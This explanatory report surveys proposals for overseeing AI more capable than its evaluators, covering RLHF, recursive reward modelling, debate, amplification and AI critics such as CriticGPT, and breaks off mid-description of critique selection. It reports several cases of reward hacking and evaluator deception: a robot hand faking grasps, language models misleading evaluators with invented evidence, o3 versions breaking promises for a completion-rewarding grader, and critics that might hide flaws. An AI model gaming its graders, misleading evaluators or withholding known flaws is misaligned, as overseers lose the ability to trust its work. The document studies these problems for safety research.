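# Recursive reward modelling and market-making: two proposals for overseeing AI models more capable than their evaluators

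## Judging work that the judge could not have done

Training from human feedback, a standard way of teaching AI models to do what people want, depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Recursive reward modelling and market-making are two proposals for extending it to tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge on their own. In recursive reward modelling, which a group at DeepMind proposed in 2018, people judge the results with help from AI assistants they have trained for the purpose. In market-making, which the researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, one model predicts what a person would conclude after hearing a second model's arguments, and the second model is rewarded for arguments that change the prediction.

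### Training from human feedback

Some goals, such as a backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two ways of training a simulated robot to do a backflip. A robot trained with a reward formula that took the researchers two hours to write learned to flip, but less elegantly than one trained on a person's choices, which took less than an hour of that person's time.

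*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, sets out the choice-based method in full. An agent (a model that acts) tries things out in its environment. A human evaluator watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score behaviour so that the scores predict which clip the evaluator would pick. The agent trains by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to raise its score, and its new behaviour supplies clips for the next round of comparisons.

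A short formula ties the scores to the choices. Call the total score of a clip R. The reward model's estimate of the probability that the evaluator prefers clip A to clip B is

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance of being chosen. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these estimates match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

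The reward model saves labour. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model evaluated the rest. Developers of language models use the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with written answers instead of clips.

But the agent learns only from the score, which reflects only what the evaluator noticed. In an example from OpenAI, researchers wanted a robot to grasp objects, and evaluators watched it through a camera. The agent learned to hover with its hand between the camera and the object. On screen this looked like a grasp, so it could earn the same score as a real one, and nothing in the training favoured real grasps. The researchers could fix this because they had noticed the trick. They added thick white lines to the picture, which let evaluators judge depth.

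Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models, using paid evaluators and tasks with known answers. One task was programming. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the share of programs approved by evaluators with ten minutes per program rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. The evaluators' error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%.

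That reward was designed to copy the evaluators' blind spot, so the programming result is less surprising than it looks. The question-answering task is better evidence because one of its reward models was trained on ordinary user preferences from ChatbotArena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Evaluators still accepted wrong answers 70.2% of the time after training, up from 46.7% before. They had three minutes per question and the models were small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to careful experts and current systems, but its direction is what one would expect from the robot hand example.

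The problem has persisted as models have improved. Paul Christiano, the first author of the original human-feedback paper and now a member of OpenAI's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports him saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator wants. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, connects the lectures' warning to training, explaining that RLHF rewards a high score rather than real help and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano told the same audience that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In an interview the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said he thinks that better graders will help for the next few model generations, and that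 no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The researchers took unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about the grader. Some copies read that it rewards finishing the task, others that it rewards honesty. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards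 honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So on this task, the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on. Ordinary testing would have trouble revealing this, because a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task being judged. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds to this definition that a solution should use the AI's own growing abilities to keep human feedback accurate as models pass expert level.

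### Whether checking is easier than doing

Proposals of this kind rely on work being easier to check than to do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks people want solved, evaluating the outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" can mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or it can have a more formal meaning from the theory of computation.

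A sudoku can be much easier to check than to solve. Filling in the grid may take an hour of false starts, but checking it only requires inspecting the 27 rows, columns and three-by-three boxes and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged. The checker doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer.

A ten-year strategy for a company is harder to judge, because its quality depends on consequences that nobody can observe yet. The judge has to forecast them, which is most of the work of writing the strategy. Waiting ten years to see the results would help only a little, since luck would also affect them, and training cannot wait that long. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also uses long-term planning as its example of a task where people may find it hard to work out the right action.

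Leike and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions are an exception to their assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. A judge can check a bare "yes" only by answering the question again. They propose asking for an explanation too, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. This is sensible, but the check then depends on the explanation. In the question-answering experiments of Wen and colleagues, the trained models argued for their answers, and evaluators' comments showed that the arguments for wrong answers often relied on cherry-picked or invented evidence.

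Length alone can also close the gap. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. Comparing two entries is easy. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and violates at least one, checking a single requirement at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is weak. If one of a hundred requirements is violated, an organiser who checks ten at random will miss it nine times in ten. A computer would check all hundred, but people tire and make mistakes. A reviewer may be unable to verify a long mathematical proof in one pass, even if every line of it is simple.

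### Debate and amplification

The proposals in this report draw heavily on two older ideas for helping the judge. One is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each model gains by exposing the other's faults. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses Go to illustrate how debate can help a judge. A person who cannot tell from the board which side is ahead can find out more easily by watching the rest of the game. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, *AI safety via debate* offers the hope that at every equilibrium (a state in which neither debater can gain by changing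 its behaviour alone) both models try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Like debate, market-making rewards a model for finding the argument that changes the judge's mind.

Amplification, which Christiano and others also put forward in 2018, breaks the question into pieces. To decide whether an engineering report on a bridge is sound, for example, a person asks a model whether the load figures match the survey, whether the steel meets the standard, and so on, then combines the answers into a verdict that neither could have reached in one go. A new model is then trained to give that verdict directly. Because the new model can answer harder sub-questions than the old one, the person can take on a harder question, and the process repeats. Recursive reward modelling follows the same process, but the task it breaks up is evaluating another model's work. Combining the answers does not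 always produce a good verdict, however. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Three questions for any such scheme

Three questions help in assessing any scheme for scalable oversight: what behaviour scores best under it, whether training produces that behaviour, and whether the evaluator's final judgement can be trusted. A good answer to one does not imply good answers to the others.

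Under plain human feedback, the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator scores best, and for the robot this included hovering in front of the object. A scheme improves on that if a model that gets the best possible score under its training rule would be honest. Whether debate achieves this seems to vary with the subject. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of two models arguing over the solution to a system of algebraic equations, where the judge can easily establish who is right and the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. That is much less obvious for a choice between two immigration policies, which the paper lists among the questions people might want to debate.

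An honest debater may have a winning strategy that training never finds. Lechner and colleagues complain that theorists have mostly assumed that debaters already know how the judge decides, and have largely ignored learning. In their own model, the debaters must work out the judge's rule from verdicts on one question at a time, and never see the true answers. The researchers construct cases in which two opposed debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases show that a proof about the best strategy does not settle whether debaters can learn it. But they are worst cases, built to prove that point, and give little evidence of how often similar cases arise in practice.

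Lechner and colleagues find that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause disproportionately many mistakes by the learner. For any fixed number d above one, they describe a learning problem on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge never errs, but k wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true labels apart from a few corrupted ones, its error rate can eventually fall to the rate of corruption, but in learning by debate it may stay well above that.

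Kenton and colleagues tested how much argument helps a weak judge, using stronger language models as debaters and weaker ones as judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When a single adviser chose which answer to defend, the judge found it equally convincing whether the choice was right or wrong, so training on such verdicts would risk reinforcing the adviser's errors. With an opponent, the judge was much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. Yet compared with a judge who answered alone, debate gave a clear advantage only on reading tasks where the debaters had the text and the judge did not. On the other tasks, where the debaters had the same information as the judge and were merely more able, the advantage was small or absent. Debate therefore helped least with the gap in ability, which is the gap scalable oversight has to close. However, the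 models date from 2024 and nobody had trained the debaters to win or the judges to judge, so trained debaters might do better.

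## Recursive reward modelling: training assistants to help people evaluate

Debate helps a judge by setting two models against each other. Recursive reward modelling divides up the judge's work and trains AI assistants to do the parts. Leike and colleagues proposed it for work that people cannot evaluate alone. Such work may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a company's computer network. Its effects may come late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Or there may be too many numbers to look at, as in a neural network.

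### Building the chain

People first use ordinary reward modelling to train an agent, A1, on a task they can evaluate without help. A1 then helps them judge a second agent, A2, whose task is too hard for them to evaluate alone. A2 in turn helps them judge A3, and so on.

A1 learns to help a person judge A2's work, not to do an easier version of A2's task. If A2 writes software, for example, A1 might look for bugs in it. A1 can also supply background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret what is happening inside A2, or solve a sub-problem that the person has split off.

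People stay involved at every level, but they do a smaller share of the evaluation as the chain grows. Leike and colleagues expect people to hand over details once they trust the systems that handle them. They compare the result to a company in which each manager, up to the CEO, evaluates only the people directly below, with help from other teams. If everyone is competent, the company can solve problems that nobody in it could solve, or even evaluate quickly, alone. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) was less hopeful about real institutions, though, guessing that they evaluate worse at higher levels and that this is part of the reason they often fail to serve their purpose.

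### Judging a fantasy novel

The main example in the 2018 proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Having people read and compare the novels without help would be very slow. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours to read, so comparing two takes more than thirteen. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, needed about 50,000 comparisons (Leike, 2022, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*). That many comparisons of novels would take one full-time reader more than 300 years.

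The evaluator therefore gets an assistant that summarises the plot and how the characters develop, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing much less text, and most educated people could do it.

People train the assistant by ordinary reward modelling. An evaluator reads two plot summaries of the same book and picks the better one, but has to know the book to tell which is more accurate. Evaluators could start with books they have already read, or the chain could have another level. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a real case in which a model learned to summarise books and helped evaluators who did not know a book by summarising its chapters. People can check a chapter summary without help by reading the chapter.

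Once the assistant is good enough, it can help train the novelist agent. The agent writes two novels, and the evaluator reads the assistant's reports on both, perhaps looks at some passages, and decides which is better. Leike and colleagues let the evaluator choose how to combine the reports, so one evaluator may prefer a gripping plot in clumsy prose to a dull plot in perfect prose. A reward model then learns to predict these assisted decisions, and the agent trains to raise the predicted score. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike describes this as distilling the whole tree of assistants and people into one model that predicts what they would say. Without that step, every novel written in training would have to pass through the whole tree.

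An agent that receives a single score for a whole novel learns little about which passages helped or hurt. Evaluators can judge spelling, fluency and tone one paragraph at a time, but they need longer stretches to judge plot and character. The 2018 proposal therefore also suggests dividing the reward model into levels, so that the agent gets feedback on both individual paragraphs and longer stretches.

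### Aspects that nobody examines

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike explains that a person sets up a chain for a new task by first listing what matters about the result. For a computer chip, the list might include how fast it calculates and how hot it gets. Each item becomes a task for an assistant, such as writing a report on the chip's thermal properties. If the report is also too hard to judge, the person splits that task too, and continues until they can judge every remaining task directly. Training then starts with those tasks and works up to the original one.

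Leike and colleagues say that the list of aspects must be exhaustive, because the new agent might optimise an omitted aspect in any direction, including a bad one. Suppose that nobody checks whether magic follows the same rules in chapter 30 of the novel as in chapter 3. A novel full of contradictions then scores as well as a consistent one, so the agent has no incentive to avoid them. Training may even favour contradictions, since surprising twists are easier to write if dead characters can return without explanation, and an agent rewarded for twists may learn to sacrifice consistency. Something similar happened with the robot hand that hovered in front of its object, because its evaluators could not see depth.

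The proposed remedy is to apply the scheme to the splitting itself. One agent suggests how to split the evaluation, and another suggests aspects that the first left out. This helps the person because people can often recognise an omission that they would not have thought of. Once an agent mentions the rules of magic, for example, any reader of fantasy can see that they matter. If the second agent finds nothing, the list may still be incomplete, since both agents may have overlooked the same thing. The proposal also mentions judging a split by its results in the real world, which could reveal gaps that both agents missed, but only after the results had come in.

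Leike did not expect to need such agents soon. He told the Future of Life Institute that he imagined human experts working out by hand how to divide up the evaluation, which he thought would be enough for many tasks with chains of about three to five levels. Eventually, tasks would be so far beyond people that they would not know how to do this.

Even a complete list can miss how the parts fit together. A novel with elegant prose and a strong plot may still fail because the prose is comic and the plot is tragic. An evaluator who reads a separate report on each might not notice the mismatch.

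### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues suggest that, under certain conditions, one could argue that the whole chain is aligned in much the same way as mathematicians prove statements by induction. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the number one, and that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next. It must then be true of every whole number from one upwards. For the chain, the argument goes like this:

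1. People can judge A1's work without help, so reward modelling produces an A1 that does what they intend.
2. If A(k−1) does what people intend, they can judge A(k)'s work with its help, so reward modelling produces an A(k) that does what they intend.
3. Every agent in the chain therefore does what people intend.

The second step requires each assistant's task to be simpler than the task it helps to judge. Otherwise the chain may never reach a task that people can judge directly. The novel example meets this condition, but software written by an untrusted model may not. Leike pointed out in 2022 that if reviewers cannot safely run a program, rewriting it themselves could be easier than finding a flaw the model has hidden in it.

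Leike also discusses a harder case, in which a hypothetical model predicts biological processes extremely well but cannot explain its predictions. If it designs a drug, people with an equally capable assistant still cannot tell whether the drug is safe without testing it on patients, and trials would miss side effects that appear very slowly. Leike proposes rejecting work that the model cannot support with evidence. This is cautious, but people would have to use less efficient alternatives or do such tasks themselves, even when the model's answer was right.

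Reward modelling also has to work at each level. In 2018 the evidence for this was mixed, even in simple video games. Leike and colleagues reproduce a comparison of learned rewards with the real scores in nine Atari games. The two matched well in games such as Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Even with an accurate reward model, the agent may never learn the behaviour that the reward favours, for example if it explores too little. Later results with language models were more encouraging. OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with a reward model, to a model a hundred times larger that was not. This supports the first step of the induction, since people could mostly judge InstructGPT's work without help.

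The argument also assumes that the evaluator's own judgement is reliable. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to this assumption in response to Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post announcing the proposal on the forum LessWrong. He argued that people are only known to be safe in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI might change their surroundings so much that their judgement stops being reliable. Leike agreed that the problem was important but considered it outside the scope of the paper, which deals with aligning one agent to one user.

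Wei Dai replied that the problem arises with one user too. He described a user whose preferences are sensible in familiar situations and partly random elsewhere. An agent that satisfies the random preferences would count as aligned under a naive definition, but many people would find that unacceptable. The induction does not rule this out, because at best it shows that the agents do what the evaluator, with help, would approve of.

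### How errors build up

The argument also needs errors to stay bounded. Each step in a proof by induction is exact, but assistants make mistakes that affect the training of the next agent. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether small mistakes grow along the chain or training can dampen them. A year later, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team had not done much work on this.

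If a chain has four levels and each one independently gives a wrong verdict in 5% of cases, all four are right in about 81.5% of cases (0.95⁴). At least one is wrong in the other 18.5% or so.

Now suppose that each level has three assistants that make independent mistakes and vote on the verdict. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

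At least one of the four levels is then wrong in about 2.9% of cases. This low error rate is the appeal of ensembles (groups of models whose answers are combined), which the 2018 proposal mentions as one way to reduce errors.

But the improvement depends on the assistants making their mistakes independently. If all three share a blind spot, they make the same mistakes, and the vote is no more accurate than a single assistant. Even if a shared blind spot accounts for just one of the five percentage points in each assistant's error rate and the other mistakes are independent, at least one level is wrong in about 5.8% of cases, twice as many as with full independence.

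Real assistants would probably have a lot in common. Leike and colleagues say the agents in a chain may even be copies of the same model, which would save training but make shared blind spots likely. According to OpenAI, one limitation of AI-assisted evaluation is that it can amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) worries that automated research by a few closely related models would lose a safeguard of human science, which corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes.

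The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats mistakes as random. An agent trained to raise its score will tend to move towards whatever its judges wrongly approve of. An assistant that misjudges 5% of ordinary novels may misjudge a much larger share of those the agent writes after training. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators similarly made more mistakes after the model's training.

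On the other hand, a mistake at one level need not affect the next. Let e(k) be the share of wrong verdicts at level k. Each level adds some mistakes of its own, b, and passes on those of the level below, multiplied by a factor a:

e(k) = a × e(k−1) + b

If every level adds 5% of its own, the error rate develops as follows.

| Factor a | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
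| 0.5 | 5% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 35% | 75% |

If half of the errors carry over to the next level, the error rate never exceeds 10%, however long the chain. If all of them carry over, it rises by five percentage points per level, reaching 20% at the fourth. The formula gives 20% rather than 18.5% because it counts a case with two errors twice. If each wrong verdict leads to two at the next level, most verdicts are wrong by the fourth. The error rate stays bounded in a chain of any length only if the factor is below one.

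An evaluator who checks the assistant's reports can lower the factor. If the assistant reports a bug that does not exist, the evaluator can look at the line and dismiss the report. A missed bug is more dangerous because the evaluator has no report to check. The factor therefore depends heavily on which kind of mistake the assistants make.

### Problems inherited from reward modelling

Several difficulties with reward modelling get worse in a chain, including the amount of feedback it needs. If each evaluation splits into four parts, an agent with three levels of assistants below it requires training on 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 tasks. The amount of feedback could be much smaller than this suggests, since a model that can summarise plots probably needs little extra feedback to summarise character development. Leike hopes for such savings but does not want to rely on them untested. He wants people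 to be able to evaluate each assistant's task separately and then use that assistant to evaluate the task above, so that human judgements support every level.

Another difficulty is distribution shift, where a model is given material unlike what it was trained on. An assistant that learned to summarise ordinary fantasy novels may fail on the strange ones that an agent writes late in its training. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that training all the agents together might work better in practice, so that the assistants learn from the work they will have to assess. But this weakens the induction, which assumes that A(k−1) is already trustworthy when A(k) starts to learn. If both are changing at once, errors in one can affect the other.

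An agent can also earn reward through a loophole, which is called reward hacking. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gives an example from Hero, an Atari game in which players earn points for shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand close to a spider and start shooting, then turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward anyway, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely.

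Leike and colleagues also show that when researchers trained a new agent on a reward model that no longer received feedback, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. They say the difficulty of preventing this in practice is possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

Continued human feedback can close such loopholes in a game, because a person can see that the shot missed, but in a chain of assistants the person may see only what the assistants report. The novelist agent might learn to write passages that make the summariser describe a weak plot as a strong one, and an evaluator who read only the summary would have no reason to object. The 2018 proposal suggests training other agents to look for weaknesses in the reward model and having people review what those agents find, but warns that this might require more feedback than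 people can provide.

### How it differs from amplification

In the same LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai asked what was new about the DeepMind proposal, since amplification also uses a model's help with parts of a problem to train its successor. Christiano had already described in an earlier post how reward modelling could be applied recursively. Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. His group had thought of amplification as training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning, which is quite different. If the term meant something broader, he found it hard to say what would not count, since even the Go program AlphaGo seemed to qualify.

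Christiano confirmed that he used the term broadly for procedures that alternate between making an agent more capable and training an efficient new agent from the result. He wrote that recursive reward modelling fits this description, although he understood that the DeepMind group had developed it mostly independently.

The general idea was therefore not new. Wei Dai was glad that more people would work on the idea but disappointed that DeepMind did not seem to have an approach whose chances of success were independent of Christiano's. If the two approaches share a structure, a flaw in that structure would affect both.

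People still do different work in amplification and recursive reward modelling. Suppose someone wants to know how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an example from Leike and colleagues. In the version of amplification that imitates experts, a person shows the model how to break the question down by asking for Denmark's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. The model learns to reason in the same way. In recursive reward modelling, the model can find the answer in any way, and people break down only the evaluation.

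Leike gave another illustration in the discussion under Vika's post. One agent proposes a plan and another names the plan's largest weakness. A person then decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. (The 2018 paper compares such exchanges to logical formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for all".)

An agent that is free to find its own methods could surpass the people who train it, which is difficult through imitation alone, but its behaviour is also harder to foresee. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) examines both effects by asking what each proposal would produce if its training were perfect. He treats recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

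Perfect imitation would produce something equivalent to an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Because this tree consists only of people, we can reason about what it would do. The tree for recursive reward modelling also contains models optimised for reward, some of which might be deceptive. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether a tree containing such models would be aligned.

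The models in this tree could consider ideas that no person would produce, and could learn long-term strategies, because their reward can depend on the outcome of many steps rather than on whether someone approves of each one. Hubinger counts both abilities as capability advantages and potential dangers. People may want a planner to find strategies that take a hundred steps to work, but they may find it hard to recognise a harmful one at step ten.

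The agents might also compete with one another. For example, if the assistant that summarises plots came to want a particular novel to win, instead of caring only about how people rate its current summary, it could slant its summaries towards that novel. The assistant that assesses the prose might prefer a different novel and slant its assessments towards that one. Hubinger warns that models which value the final output differently might "jockey for control of the tree", making the results less useful as well as less safe.

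Hubinger connects this danger to models that are not myopic over an episode, meaning that they optimise for more than the reward from a single run of their task. For other forms of amplification, he suggests checking that a model is myopic at every step. That check may be unavailable here, because reward modelling can deliberately reward long-term results. Checking for myopia over a whole episode might still be possible but could be much harder. Reward modelling might compensate for this by producing assistants that are better at inspecting other models. His analysis is theoretical, so it identifies ways the scheme could fail but not how likely they are.

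### Leike's later accounts

In 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that recursive reward modelling was still only an idea. It was hard to test because an experiment needed a task that people could not evaluate directly but that the systems of the time could do. He suggested an artificial test in which an amateur judges whether a chess position is checkmate while an assistant colours the threatened squares. But he thought researchers could learn much of the same from simpler experiments. He also doubted the method would suit subjects such as moral philosophy. People can judge whether a book on ethics is original or makes intuitive sense, but he did not know how they could tell whether it had changed their values in the right direction.

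By August 2022 Leike was working at OpenAI, which described recursive reward modelling as the basis of its main research direction. His aims for it had become more modest since the 2018 proposal, which called for methods that would keep working with superhuman agents in a wide variety of domains and dismissed anything less as a stopgap. In December 2022 Leike wrote that recursive reward modelling "won't scale indefinitely" and does not need to. He thought it only has to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do much of the alignment research, and that these systems could then find better methods. In Filan's 2023 interview with him, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he presented it as one of several techniques for scalable oversight, alongside debate, amplification and market-making.

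In a 2023 talk, Leike describes the chain in terms of task difficulty. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks without help. For level-two tasks, they need an assistant whose work is at level one. Writing a large program might be a level-two task, because people would miss many bugs but can confirm a bug that an assistant points out. A level-three task needs an assistant whose work is at level two, so people can no longer check that assistant without help.

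Leike thought the main difficulty was knowing when to trust such an assistant. A model may become better than people at judging a task's level. If it recognises a level-four task while its evaluators can handle only level three, it can misbehave without being caught. Leike did not know how people could reliably work out a task's level, but he agreed with an audience member that level two alone would be very useful.

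Leike (2024) continued to defend the basic idea in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, arguing that AI help makes evaluation easier for people and that the assistant's work is easier to evaluate than the work it helps to judge. But in January 2026, when he was at Anthropic, he reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult tasks without clear-cut right answers. The team had focused its scalable oversight research on these tasks for much of 2025. He did not really know why progress had been poor, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers did not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques could not help much.

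Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but Leike thinks people can automate much of it without solving this problem in general. Some areas have measurable results, such as how well a monitoring system withstands attacks. He also expects that alignment researchers will be able to understand the work of an automated researcher about as capable as they are, since it will be working in their field.

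## AI critics for human reviewers of summaries, code and research

Researchers have tested the first step of recursive reward modelling, in which an AI assistant helps a person judge another model's work. In most of these tests, the assistant writes a critique describing the work's faults. In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike called a critic the simplest kind of assistant.

For this step to succeed, the critic must find real faults, people must judge better with its help, and an agent trained on their judgements must improve. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. A critic that finds many bugs can still make people worse judges if it also convinces them of bugs that do not exist. Better judgements may still fail to improve the agent if the remaining mistakes all favour the same kind of bad work.

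### Finding faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. The models learned both tasks by imitating people's examples. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

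In the main experiment, paid labellers listed as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional faults were minor, but some were serious.

A longer list could mean only that labellers accepted bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without it, so the share of bad ones hardly changed. Help raised the number of valid criticisms from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary.

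Larger models wrote summaries whose faults were harder to find, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging for schemes in which critics have to keep up with agents. However, Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained by reinforcement learning. Their task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, so help could make little difference.

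*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied AI critics to code from ChatGPT's training data. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained with ordinary reward modelling on contractors' ratings of several critiques of the same code.

For most of the training data, the contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. This meant that when they rated critiques of the code, they knew of at least one fault that a good critique should mention. They tested the bugs on an existing critic and aimed for ones that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

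In the first step of the induction proposed by Leike and colleagues, people judge an assistant's work without help. For code critics, this step worked better when bugs had been planted in the code beforehand. Contractors agreed with one another less often when they compared critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests. However, planting bugs works only for faults that people know how to make.

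CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. The researchers roughly estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many bugs as CriticGPT. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

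McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They are sure that some people could outperform the models. But the reviewers came from the same group that supplied feedback for ChatGPT, which makes them the right comparison for a study of training data. The code was usually short, which is a bigger limitation. A critic might find it much harder to detect or explain a bug caused by several files interacting.

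### Faults that a model recognises but does not state

A critic helps only with the faults it mentions. Saunders and colleagues asked whether their models could recognise bad summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them. People often make judgements they can't explain. Almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog, for example, but would find it hard to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat and not a dog.

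To measure recognition, the researchers had a model write two summaries and kept the one that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. To measure explanation, they had the model write a critique of each summary, asked a person how serious the stated flaw was, and kept the summary with the less serious flaw. They then compared the quality of the summaries kept under each method. If those chosen using the model's ratings are better, the ratings contain information about flaws that the critiques leave out.

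Models' ability to recognise faults selected better summaries than their ability to explain them, and the gap stayed about the same size as models became more capable. Among the artificial tasks, recognition also did better in a logic puzzle, but explanation did better in addition and in multiple-choice questions about a text. One likely reason is that the test gives explanation an advantage. A person checks each critique, or a program does in the artificial tasks, so a model can do well by guessing at faults and having the bad guesses rejected.

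Some of a model's ability to recognise bad summaries may also be of little use for critiquing them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to identify labellers by their writing style and guess that some make more mistakes than others. It could then predict that a summary was bad without knowing of any specific fault.

Leike told Filan that a large gap between the flaws a model can recognise and those it reports would be very worrying. An agent might hide malicious code in a program while a copy of the same model serves as the critic. If the critic can recognise the code but does not report it, the human reviewer gets no warning. A small gap would be more reassuring, since the critic would presumably report the code its copy had hidden.

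This reasoning depends on properly measuring how well a model recognises flaws. Filan pointed out that a model trained on people's labels might learn to recognise work that merely seems flawed to them. Leike proposed in response that models insert flaws on purpose and people verify why each altered version is worse, which should be easier than finding the flaw.

### Real faults and invented ones

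An AI critic is more likely to find a real bug if it lists more possible bugs. McAleese and colleagues found critics that reported nonexistent bugs more often also caught more of the real ones.

Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a serious bug. A cautious critic reports bugs in 12 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80, so 60% of its reports are right. A less cautious critic reports bugs in 18 of the 20 and in 40 of the other 80. It misses two bugs, but only 31% of its reports are right, and an evaluator who believed them all would mark down half of the programs without a serious bug.

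To control this balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

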